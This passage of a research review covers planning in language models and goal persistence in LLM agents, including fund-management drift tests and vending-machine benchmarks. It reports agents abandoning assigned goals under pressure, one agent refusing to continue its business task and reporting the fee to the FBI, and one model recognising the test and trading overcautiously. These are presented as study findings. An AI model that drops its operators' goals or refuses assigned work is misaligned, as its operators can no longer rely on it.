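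In a second test, models had to do a simple subtraction and then write a sentence such as "there is 1 dog". The smaller models could subtract, but they wrote "there are 1 dog". The model with 8 billion parameters chose the right verb every time, but 14 billion was the smallest size that passed both tests, so the two abilities appear at different model sizes.

To test for causes, Hanna and Ameisen also used a second network to find features. It turns the input h of one part of the model into a list of features

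z = f(Wh + b)

where W and b are learned numbers and f sets most of the features to zero. Another learned matrix, D, turns features back into activity. To change the features from z to z′, the researchers add D(z′ − z) to that part's output.

Setting the features for the planned word to zero made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had got right. Multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely in cases they had got wrong, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models write by default. The changes also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism, but far fewer planning features are active when they fail.

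The "accountant" feature evidently promotes "an" mostly through other features that favour "an". When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, leaving only its direct influence, the effect was much weaker. This is evidence against the objection that the feature promotes "an" simply because the two words so often occur together. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog". The same approach had little success with the Spanish articles "el" and "la", perhaps because these models are weaker in Spanish.

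The plans in these tests extend only one or two words ahead. Couplets require longer plans, and the Qwen-3 models were less successful at them. The largest of the five found a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyming sound and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then rhymed with the new sound in about 40 per cent of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

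To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from each new line and from the model's original line, then had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new sound. If the model had built the new line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have completed that line more successfully than the original, but it did equally well with both. The models appear to start the second line without preparing for a particular rhyme and to retrieve the right sound from earlier text as the line nears its end.

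The models showed some signs of shorter-range preparation. When the researchers strengthened the features for words such as "night" or "dream" in fragments of children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a phrase that led up to the word, such as "in the night" or "a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but even for a model with 14 billion parameters, only about 10 per cent of outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

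### Information a model has but does not use

The poem study and the Qwen-3 study disagree about couplets, perhaps only because they studied different models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared 14 models from three families. They first trained probes to predict the rhyme from the activity at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes trained on the first word of the second line, and the gap tended to grow with model size. By this measure, planning looks widespread in large models.

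They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a run in which the first line ended differently, for example in "fear" instead of "fright". If the model relies on what it has stored there, its second line should rhyme with "fear". They also tried replacing the activity at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when they replaced the activity in all layers.

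| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model uses the information at the line break. The other models also contain that information there, but they use the rhyming word itself, which is a record of the constraint. Model size alone cannot explain this difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model and does not use the information at the line break.

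In Gemma, the information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens. Changing only what these five heads copied from the last word produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time. Replacing all the activity at the best single layer did so 63 per cent of the time. Random sets of heads had no effect. Each percentage comes from only five pairs of first lines with 20 completions each, so the figures are uncertain, but the difference between Gemma's 67 per cent and the rest is too large to be sampling error.

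Ma and Rui's results for Qwen agree with Hanna and Ameisen's. Ma and Rui demonstrated forward planning in Gemma, but they checked only whether the final word rhymed, not whether Gemma writes the rest of the line to suit the rhyme. Among the models in these three studies, only Claude 3.5 Haiku has been shown to do this over a whole line.

Hanna and Ameisen also found, in stories, that probes could read information from models' activity that the models made little use of. Dong and colleagues had earlier counted a model as planning if a probe could predict something about a later part of its answer. Hanna and Ameisen trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence, and for some models the probes did well. But when they replaced all the activity at the end of the prompt with activity from a prompt that led to another animal, the models wrote that other animal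 less than 10 per cent of the time. The models also wrote phrases such as "a small, curious fox", in which the words before "fox" would suit many animals and so did not prepare for a fox in particular.

### Looking further ahead in stories

In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies could. A model might still represent roughly what will happen next without having settled on the wording. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, using 2,000 stories written by four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world.

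Probes reading the model's activity at the end of each event predicted the kinds of change in at least the next four events better than the overall frequency of each kind did. Stories averaged about 12 events, so this covers roughly a third of a story. But the probes beat predictors trained only on numerical summaries of the text so far for just the next event. Most of the longer-range signal may therefore come from the story so far and not from a plan. For example, a reader who has just seen two characters quarrel can also guess that their relationship will change again.

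Jung and colleagues then shifted the activations of one model, OLMo, along the probe's direction for changes between characters. Large shifts altered the share of such events as intended but made the stories somewhat worse. The same method failed in a pilot with a Gemma model, although future events were easier to decode from that model than from the other three. The OLMo result doesn't show that the model forms plans, because the researchers applied the shift at every token.

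### Looking ahead in written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but their internal activity could in principle encode the answer before they start. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from this activity at each point in a model's reasoning. One task was to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The probability the probe gave to the correct answer stayed near 50 per cent as the model counted, and passed 90 per cent only when the model had counted the last digit. On easier questions, the early activity sometimes contained a hint of the answer, which the researchers interpret as a rough guess based on familiar patterns.

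They conclude that models look only a short way ahead. This conclusion is reasonable for answers, but a model can plan how to find an answer without knowing what it will be. A delivery robot can have a complete route to an office without knowing who will open the door. The counting model could likewise have planned to go through the digits one by one, and a probe for the final answer would not detect that plan.

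### Two phases of reasoning training

Longer plans might instead develop in the model's written reasoning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems improves a model in two overlapping phases. The model first becomes reliable at execution, such as arithmetic and substitution. Further progress comes mostly from better strategy, such as trying another approach or going back to check a condition.

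To separate the two, the researchers collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They kept the 20 per cent of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Any token in one of these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", counted as planning, and every other token counted as execution. They measured the variety of the planning phrases by

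H = −Σ p log p

where p is each phrase's share of all the planning phrases. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 if the model always uses the same phrase and 2 if it uses four equally often.

Early in training, the models quickly became more confident about execution tokens. The variety of planning phrases then rose, along with accuracy and solution length. In some stronger models, the first phase was short or absent. Wang and colleagues say this supports their view that strategy drives most of the improvement, but it also shows that such training does not always go through both phases.

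They built a training method, HICRA, on this idea. Ordinary training weights whole solutions much as Kobayashi and colleagues weighted whole episodes, so every token in a solution gets the same credit A, positive if the solution did better than average and negative if it did worse. HICRA changes the credit for planning tokens to

A + 0.2 |A|

so a credit of 0.5 becomes 0.6, and a penalty of −0.5 becomes −0.4. The table compares it with GRPO, the ordinary method, on two sets of competition problems.

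| Model | AIME 2024, GRPO | AIME 2024, HICRA | Olympiad, GRPO | Olympiad, HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.5% | 73.1% | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.9% | 31.0% | 45.8% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 16.3% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.9% | 8.3% | 20.3% | 21.2% |

HICRA usually did slightly better, but the results for Llama are mixed. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain of 4.6 percentage points in the first row amounts to between one and two problems.

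The main objection is that the labels presuppose the hierarchy, because the researchers divided the tokens into strategy and execution before they looked for differences between them. Their rule finds phrases that recur across many solutions, but these phrases may not direct the reasoning that follows. A model can write "let's try a different approach" and then repeat the same approach. Removing 30 per cent of the phrases at random barely changed the training curves, but the remaining phrases came from the same rule.

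HICRA's success does not settle the question. If a model succeeds and fails equally often, with credits of 0.5 and −0.5, HICRA gives a planning token an average credit of 0.1 instead of zero. It therefore encourages these phrases whether or not they helped, which may directly cause some of the extra variety. A better test would give the same bonus to equally common phrases with no strategic role. Wang and colleagues compared HICRA with a method that encourages variety in all tokens, and HICRA did better. They also had another language model classify the errors in failed solutions, and planning errors fell more than other errors did. The drop in planning errors is better evidence for the claim because it doesn't depend on the list of phrases.

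No study appears to have directly replicated or rebutted the two-phase claim. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit, repeats it without a new test. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a reasoning model took over the writing at selected points and used planning words especially often there. But that study also identified planning by a list of keywords, which misses any planning expressed without them, so it has much of the same problem.

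Even if the two phases are real, the hierarchy may not come from reward alone. Wang and colleagues think reinforcement learning rediscovers a structure that the model inherited from solutions written by people. On the origin test, this resembles an agent learning from footage of couriers who already had parcels to deliver.

### Short plans inside, longer plans on the page

Researchers have changed plans inside language models and seen the text change to match. These plans extended anywhere from the next word or two to the end of a line. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, which makes it a short-term goal. The rhyme also had few goals above it. The word "like" helped set up "rabbit", and "rabbit" helped fulfil the researchers' request for a couplet, but none of these studies found a rhyme that served a plan for a longer poem.

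A model's written reasoning can contain plans for pages of work, and sometimes the model clearly needs to write out its steps. The models that Xu and colleagues tested did little better than chance at counting digits when they had to answer without written steps. But a model's description of its own method can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, it estimated the total along one internal path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

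That explanation came after the answer, whereas a plan comes first and can influence everything the model writes next. Anyone can check whether the later steps match the plan, but to find out whether the plan caused them, a researcher would have to alter the plan partway through and see whether the steps changed too.

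## Tests of whether language-model agents keep an assigned objective

Written plans matter most in a language-model agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program called the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the text again before writing the next command. The model's parameters don't change during a job, so the agent's objective persists only as text. Researchers can contradict that text, or surround it with a lot of other text, and measure what the agent does next.

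### Where an agent keeps its objective

A model's context window is the text it reads at each call. Developers usually put the objective at the top, in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the harness resends with every call. The harness is therefore responsible for much of the objective's persistence, as the dispatcher's computer was in the delivery example.

A model can start to miss information well before its context window is full. Every token can interact with every other, so a window ten times as long contains a hundred times as many pairs. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, recall becomes less accurate in all models as the window fills, though less sharply in some than in others.

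Long jobs therefore need somewhere outside the context window to keep the objective, and a saved plan is the simplest option. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research assistant whose lead agent saves its plan this way at the start, because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describes a similar arrangement for building software. One agent turns a request, such as building a browser, into a list of features and flags whether each passes its tests. An agent that starts later with an empty window can read the list and a progress file to find out what remains.

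Agents also write notes for themselves. While playing *Pokémon*, Anthropic's model Claude recorded how many steps it had spent training on one route and how many levels it had gained towards a target, without being told how to organise the notes. After a reset, it read them and carried on.

When the context window is nearly full, the harness can prompt the model to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. When Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, does this, it keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs, drops redundant tool results, and adds the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic also offers a milder method, which deletes old tool results that the agent could fetch again but keeps a record of each call.

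Information that a summary omits is lost unless the harness has stored it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that keeps a complete log of events outside the context window, and the agent can reread any part of it. But the agent will reread the log only if it infers that something may be missing from its context.

A lead agent can also give parts of a job to sub-agents, each with its own context window. A sub-agent gets its objective only from its instructions. When Anthropic's lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

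### One objective through a working day

Suppose someone at the parcel company asks an agent to move the delivery records to a new database. The agent must not change the old database, because the drivers still use it. The agent writes a list: move the addresses, move the parcels, move the signatures.

After an hour, the agent finishes the addresses and ticks them off. The list shows the next task but not the rule about the old database, which is only in the original message. The agent may also stop too soon. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window.

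Next, a tool call returns 30,000 tokens of parcel records, including a few hundred duplicates. The rule is still in the context window, but far back, and deleting the duplicates from the old database looks like a sensible way to make the move easier. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as emerging gradually from actions that each seem plausible at the time, and this deletion would be an example.

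A driver then interrupts to ask for a customer's phone number. The agent answers and returns to the parcels, which is easy while the list is in view. If the harness crashes instead, a new one can resume from the last event in the event log.

By the afternoon the context window is nearly full, so the model writes a summary: addresses moved, parcels half done, postcodes need reformatting, duplicates causing errors. Every item is accurate, but the summary omits the rule. The harness will send the system prompt again, but the rule was in a user's message, so the agent could now delete the duplicates without breaking any instruction it can read. Anthropic warns that aggressive summarising can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, lists silent erasure during compaction as one mechanism of goal drift. The agent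 could also lose the rule without any summary, by telling a sub-agent only to remove the duplicates.

Newer models apparently need less support from the harness to stay on course. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's engineers cleared the context window between sessions and gave a fresh agent a handoff document. They dropped these resets for Claude Opus 4.5, which had largely stopped finishing early. With Opus 4.6, they also stopped dividing the work into short stages, and the agent still worked coherently for over two hours. These are a company's accounts of its own products, not controlled experiments.

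### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each simulated quarter, the agent receives forecasts and usually a budget to invest. It has tools to check companies' emissions and trade stocks. Its goal, set in the system prompt, is either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. The fastest-growing stocks belong to high-emission companies, so the two goals conflict.

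The researchers then pressured the agent to pursue the other goal. An agent with the emissions goal might receive emails from pension funds about poor returns, news of successful competitors, and unrelated questions from colleagues. Once it started to drift, it also received news praising its new direction. None of these messages told it to change its goal.

Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit its assigned goal. The score for drift through action is

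φ_b − φ_e

where φ_b comes from a baseline run without pressure and φ_e from the test run. If the agent invests 80 per cent of its budget in the right stocks without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2. Negative results count as zero. Comparing each run with a baseline removes some of the mistakes that the agent would have made anyway.

The test covered four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, all four drifted over 30 steps. With emissions as the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. With profit as the goal, the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6, and the two larger ones above 0.9. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore the other consideration completely.

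The high scores are hard to explain as carelessness. A score above 0.9 means that the agent put less than a tenth of its budget into the right stocks. In the example quarter that the researchers print, three of the six stocks suit each goal, so choosing at random would have put about half the budget into the right ones. (Money that the agent leaves uninvested also counts as drift.)

The agents may have acted reasonably. A human fund manager whose clients all objected to the strategy might well conclude that the employer would want a change. Arike and colleagues tried to prevent the agents from drawing this conclusion by including occasional messages from the fund's management, to show that management was involved and would say if it wanted something different. But adding a few sentences to the prompt had a large effect, which suggests that some of the drift came from uncertainty about how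 strictly to interpret the goal.

### When another goal comes first

A second experiment tested more directly whether an agent can subordinate one goal to another. The system prompt told the agent to minimise emissions, but first to maximise profit until the fund had $5 billion under management, which would give it access to large environmental investments. The agent had to check the fund's size itself and, once it passed the threshold, switch to buying low-emission stocks and selling the others. Profit was therefore only a temporary subgoal. The researchers were looking for early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which an agent adopts a means as a permanent end.

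They varied how long the profit phase lasted, then measured drift over the next ten steps. They also added a score for drift through inaction, based on the share of the portfolio still in high-emission stocks at the end. If that share was 45 per cent in the test and 5 per cent in the baseline, the score was 0.4.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always switched back. It bought the right stocks even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, or more than 90,000 tokens. Its score for drift through action was zero in all 240 runs, including those with added pressure, and it showed only slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps without any pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones as the profit phase grew longer. Across models, agents consistently drifted more through inaction than through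 action.

At the end of the runs with pressure, the researchers asked the agents to state their goal, and the agents' answers broadly matched how they had traded. Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with the assigned one, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs.

Sonnet's result is good evidence of persistence and some evidence of subordination. However, the system prompt described both phases, gave the reason for putting profit first and specified which stocks to sell afterwards, so an agent could pass by following a two-part instruction without treating profit as a means. The researchers also fixed when the fund would reach $5 billion, whatever the agent did. In a stricter test, the agent might learn halfway through the profit phase that large environmental investments were now open to funds of any size. If profit was only a means, the agent should then stop pursuing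 it, without any instruction for that case.

### Why agents drift

Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift, including that the system prompt has less influence as it gets further back in the context. To test this, they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Nearly all the drift scores were much lower than in the original experiment, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

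The next explanation was that agents imitate their own recent behaviour. After dozens of steps of buying high-growth stocks, the context window is full of examples of that behaviour. To test this, the researchers replaced the agent's replies during the profit phase with random text and left the incoming messages unchanged. The more random replies the window contained, the more the agents drifted afterwards, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be affected most. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. The results are also hard to interpret because an agent that copies random text cannot trade, so it gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal.

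The last explanation was that some models remind themselves of the long-term goal while they pursue the short-term one. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a run that Sonnet had started, and Sonnet drifted more than usual when it continued one that GPT-4o mini had started. Most of the differences were again not significant, but swapping histories turned out to be useful.

### Inherited drift

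In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with models from 2025, some of them both with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons in writing before it acts. Their score at each step is

0.5 − 0.5 (S − M) / B

where S is the amount invested in stocks that suit the assigned goal, M is the amount in the others, and B is the total budget. It is 0 if everything is in the right stocks and 1 if everything is in the wrong ones. An 80–20 split gives 0.2. The score describes a single moment, so an agent that corrects its course can get back to zero.

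All the newer models showed little or no drift through 30 steps of pressure, while GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then had each newer model continue for ten steps from the record of one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking typically recognised the assigned goal but did not fully return to it.

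The table lists the newer models that consistently followed the assigned goal in each test.

| Test | Models that consistently followed the assigned goal |
|---|---|
| 30 steps of pressure | All |
| Taking over from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps of pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| Taking over after a 16-step temporary goal that GPT-4o mini had failed to drop | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking |
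| The same with a 32-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |
| New goal in the system prompt after 15 steps | All except Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without thinking |
| User's message that contradicts the system prompt | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |

The tests with a temporary goal reversed the earlier arrangement, so that low emissions were the means and profit was the end. When the newer models ran such a test from the start, without GPT-4o mini's history, they consistently recognised when to switch to the new goal. Most then drifted little, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Sonnet 4.5 had trouble acting on it.

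Changing the system prompt partway through a run helps show where an agent's goal is held. Menon and colleagues had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to assign the emissions goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without thinking kept pursuing profit. The researchers could not tell whether these models missed the change or disregarded it. Either way, the goal outlasted the instruction that created it, apparently because the record of the agent's own actions was enough to sustain it. H-JEPA's planner, by contrast, would have switched at once if someone had replaced its goal picture.

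Giving the system prompt too little priority over other messages does not seem to explain why agents drift. Qwen3-235B came third at following the system prompt over a contradictory user, yet it was among the models most likely to drift when given GPT-4o mini's history. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user, but it switched reliably when the system prompt changed.

Some of the measured drift may come from misunderstood instructions. Many models that took over from GPT-4o mini after the temporary goal invested all their new money correctly but kept the stocks it had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to use its whole budget, including existing holdings. In the takeover test with pressure, GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt omitted this requirement and recovered fully when the prompt included it. Other models improved only slightly or not at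 all, so unclear instructions cannot explain all of the drift.

The researchers also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Most models recovered much better from GPT-4o mini's history here than in the trading task. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after pressure, and only it and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after a temporary goal. Models may have done better because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Each emergency room test used only five runs, and each trading test used about ten, so inherited drift is well established for the trading task but not for agents in general.

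### Mistakes without drift

An agent can also fail a long job while pursuing the right goal throughout. If it completes each step correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ. Setting this equal to a success rate s gives

t = ln s / ln p

At even odds of success (s = 0.5), an agent with 99 per cent accuracy per step can complete a run of about 69 steps (t). With 99.9 per cent accuracy, it can complete about 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the run about ten times as long, although the improvement would hardly show in a test of single steps.

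This calculation assumes that any error makes the whole task fail, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1 per cent of steps, but a checker finds and repairs nine out of ten. The remaining error rate is 0.1 per cent, so the agent again has an even chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. A lasting goal helps because the agent can check its work against it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning from the task to measure execution errors directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task never changed, each turn supplied the next step of the plan, and there was no competing goal to drift towards, so a model that added the wrong number had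 made an execution error.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B without thinking, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. By the formula, its average accuracy was at most 95.5 per cent per step, so accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all of those answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers inserted, the less accurate the models became, including the largest. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It resembles inherited drift, since in both cases a model continues the pattern of behaviour in its context window, whether or not that behaviour was its own.

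Enabling thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking helped less against inherited drift, possibly because Qwen3's reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers, whereas an agent that takes over a portfolio has to deal with its existing holdings.

In a separate test, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. Without written reasoning, none of the large models tested could add more than six with 80 per cent accuracy. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5's figure implies about 99.99 per cent accuracy per step. Such a model could complete a very long list of simple instructions, but the test didn't measure whether it would keep its objective when something in its surroundings encouraged it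 to pursue another.

### Supervisors and missing instructions

Checking an agent's work only at the end can reveal drift after much effort has been wasted. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, from October 2026, instead uses reinforcement learning to train a separate steering agent that watches the work as it proceeds and learns to detect and correct drift. A supervisor like this could make the whole system more reliable, but it would also make the persistence test harder to apply to the working agent, because the supervisor would be keeping track of part of the objective for it.

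The trading experiments kept the system prompt in the context window throughout, so they did not test whether a rule can be lost when the history is summarized, as in the example of the delivery records. An experimenter could test that by giving the same agent the same job with a full history, a summary, or a summary plus its own notes, and checking whether it still obeyed a rule from the first message.

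### Assigned goals and trained ones

In all these experiments, people chose the top-level goal and wrote it down. In the tests with a temporary goal, they also chose the subgoal and when the agent should drop it. The results are therefore evidence about whether agents keep a goal and, to a lesser extent, whether they subordinate one goal to another, but they cannot show that an agent formed a long-term goal itself. Arike and colleagues studied only behaviour and made no claims about what the models represented internally.

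A high drift score also doesn't rule out a lasting goal. Pressure worked best on the 2024 models when messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. In the emergency-room test, messages pressed the agent to treat the sickest patients first, and critically ill patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step. An agent that moved them ahead of insured patients with minor injuries would score as drifting. It might have lost track of its instructions, or it might have acted on a concern for patients that came from its training and lasts much longer than any system prompt.

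Finding out whether an agent's top-level goal comes from its training or its prompt would require tests in which the same trained concern conflicts with many different assigned goals. If an agent put the sickest patients first whether its instructions favoured the insured, the youngest or the first to arrive, concern for patients would more likely be its top-level goal than anything in the prompt.

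## Observations of language-model agents on long projects

The drift tests lasted a few dozen steps, and researchers chose in advance what might draw the agent away from its goal. On longer projects, agents also run into problems that nobody planned. Researchers have observed agents over days of real work and over simulated periods of up to a year.

### A vending machine in 2025

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a small simulated business to run. The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day for its site. It had to do several simple jobs, which were finding suppliers, ordering goods by email, stocking a vending machine, setting prices and collecting the cash. A run could last 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens, but the agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens. It could save notes outside that window.

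Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, well above the $844 of the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that failed.

Most of the failures began when the agent tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent told a helper program to stock the machine on the morning of that date. Sometimes the goods did not arrive until later in the day, so the helper reported that they were not in storage, and the agent only had to wait for them.

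In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. The agent had not lost its instructions, since the harness repeatedly sent it messages to continue its mission, but it kept refusing. This clearly fails the persistence test, because the agent abandoned its goal after one errand meant to serve that goal failed.

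In another poor run, Sonnet blamed its weak sales on the location and began looking into permits for a new one. This subgoal did serve the higher goal, since a better site would have helped the business, but it rested on a false belief. Sales were weak because the agent had misunderstood how to stock the machine.

Claude 3.5 Haiku spent much of one run demanding a refund from a supplier that had sent the goods. It shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second. Haiku may have first sought the refund to save the business, but it kept demanding one while the business ran out of money. It may also have been continuing the pattern of its earlier emails, much as the models Sinha and colleagues tested kept making errors once their context contained some.

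A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, but more than 800 messages later it found that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock. It then had the machine stocked and made some sales.

### Whether the agents ran out of memory

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the failures came from a full context window. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day the window filled and the average day sales stopped was only 0.167. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its window did. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one. They conclude that growing input cannot be the only cause of the failures.

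That conclusion seems right, but the correlation supports it only weakly. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days and took 111 days to fill its context window. The correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Even a high correlation would be hard to interpret, because a model that uses few tokens per simulated day will fill its window later and also get through more days.

Once the context window is full, each new message also displaces an old one, so an agent that fails 51 days later could still be missing something it read in the first week. The records of individual runs are more informative, and in them the usual cause of failure is a wrong conclusion about a delivery.

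### A simulated year in 2026

The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the original. The system prompt supplies the top-level goal, which is to maximise profits and the bank balance.

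The table gives average balances for some of the newer models. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from November. Those for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after one year, thousand dollars |
|---|---|
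| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2 |

These amounts are not comparable with the 2025 results, because the rules and the length of the run have changed. How long the agents keep working is easier to compare. In 2025, every model stopped selling, on average, before its run ended. According to Andon Labs, the best models now tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year.

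Language-model agents are still far from the best possible result on *Vending-Bench 2*. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly four times Gemini 4 Carbon's balance. This figure is not the result of a person running the machine for a simulated year.

An agent can score poorly without losing track of its goal. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details of the original paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap, and it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. 新智元 reports that Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result. Fable also bargained poorly and paid 40 per cent more for the same goods.

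Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that agents running real vending machines regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None made a meaningful profit, even though staff often stepped in. The agents' trained helpfulness may have outweighed their assigned goal.

### Twenty machines and a set of rules

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put one agent in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. The machines shared a warehouse and stood in places such as factories, campuses and hotels. The agent began with 40,000 yuan and could choose from 1,372 products. Deliveries took three days, and every visit to restock a machine cost 35 yuan. The researchers based customer demand on sales records from real machines.

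One study compared five models with a program that followed fixed rules. The program estimated demand from the previous 30 days, restocked each site weekly, chose products by their past sales and tried small price changes.

| Agent | Final net assets, thousand yuan | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 |
| Rule-based program | 211 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 |
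| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 |

All 15 runs with language models made money, but only the three with GPT-6.1 Sol outperformed the rules. All the tests took place in a single simulated world, so the ranking might be different in another.

The rule-based program restocks a machine because a week has passed and the shelf has gaps. Its programmers worked out why that serves profit, so the program only has to follow the rules. An agent can therefore run a business steadily for six months without its own hierarchy of goals. Good results over a long period are weak evidence that it has one.

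Between days 136 and 169, one Kimi K3 agent placed six orders for the same 21 products, although some of those products sold nothing in that time. It ordered 80 more units of one product when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. Orders are useful only if they lead to sales, but the agent kept ordering after they had stopped doing so.

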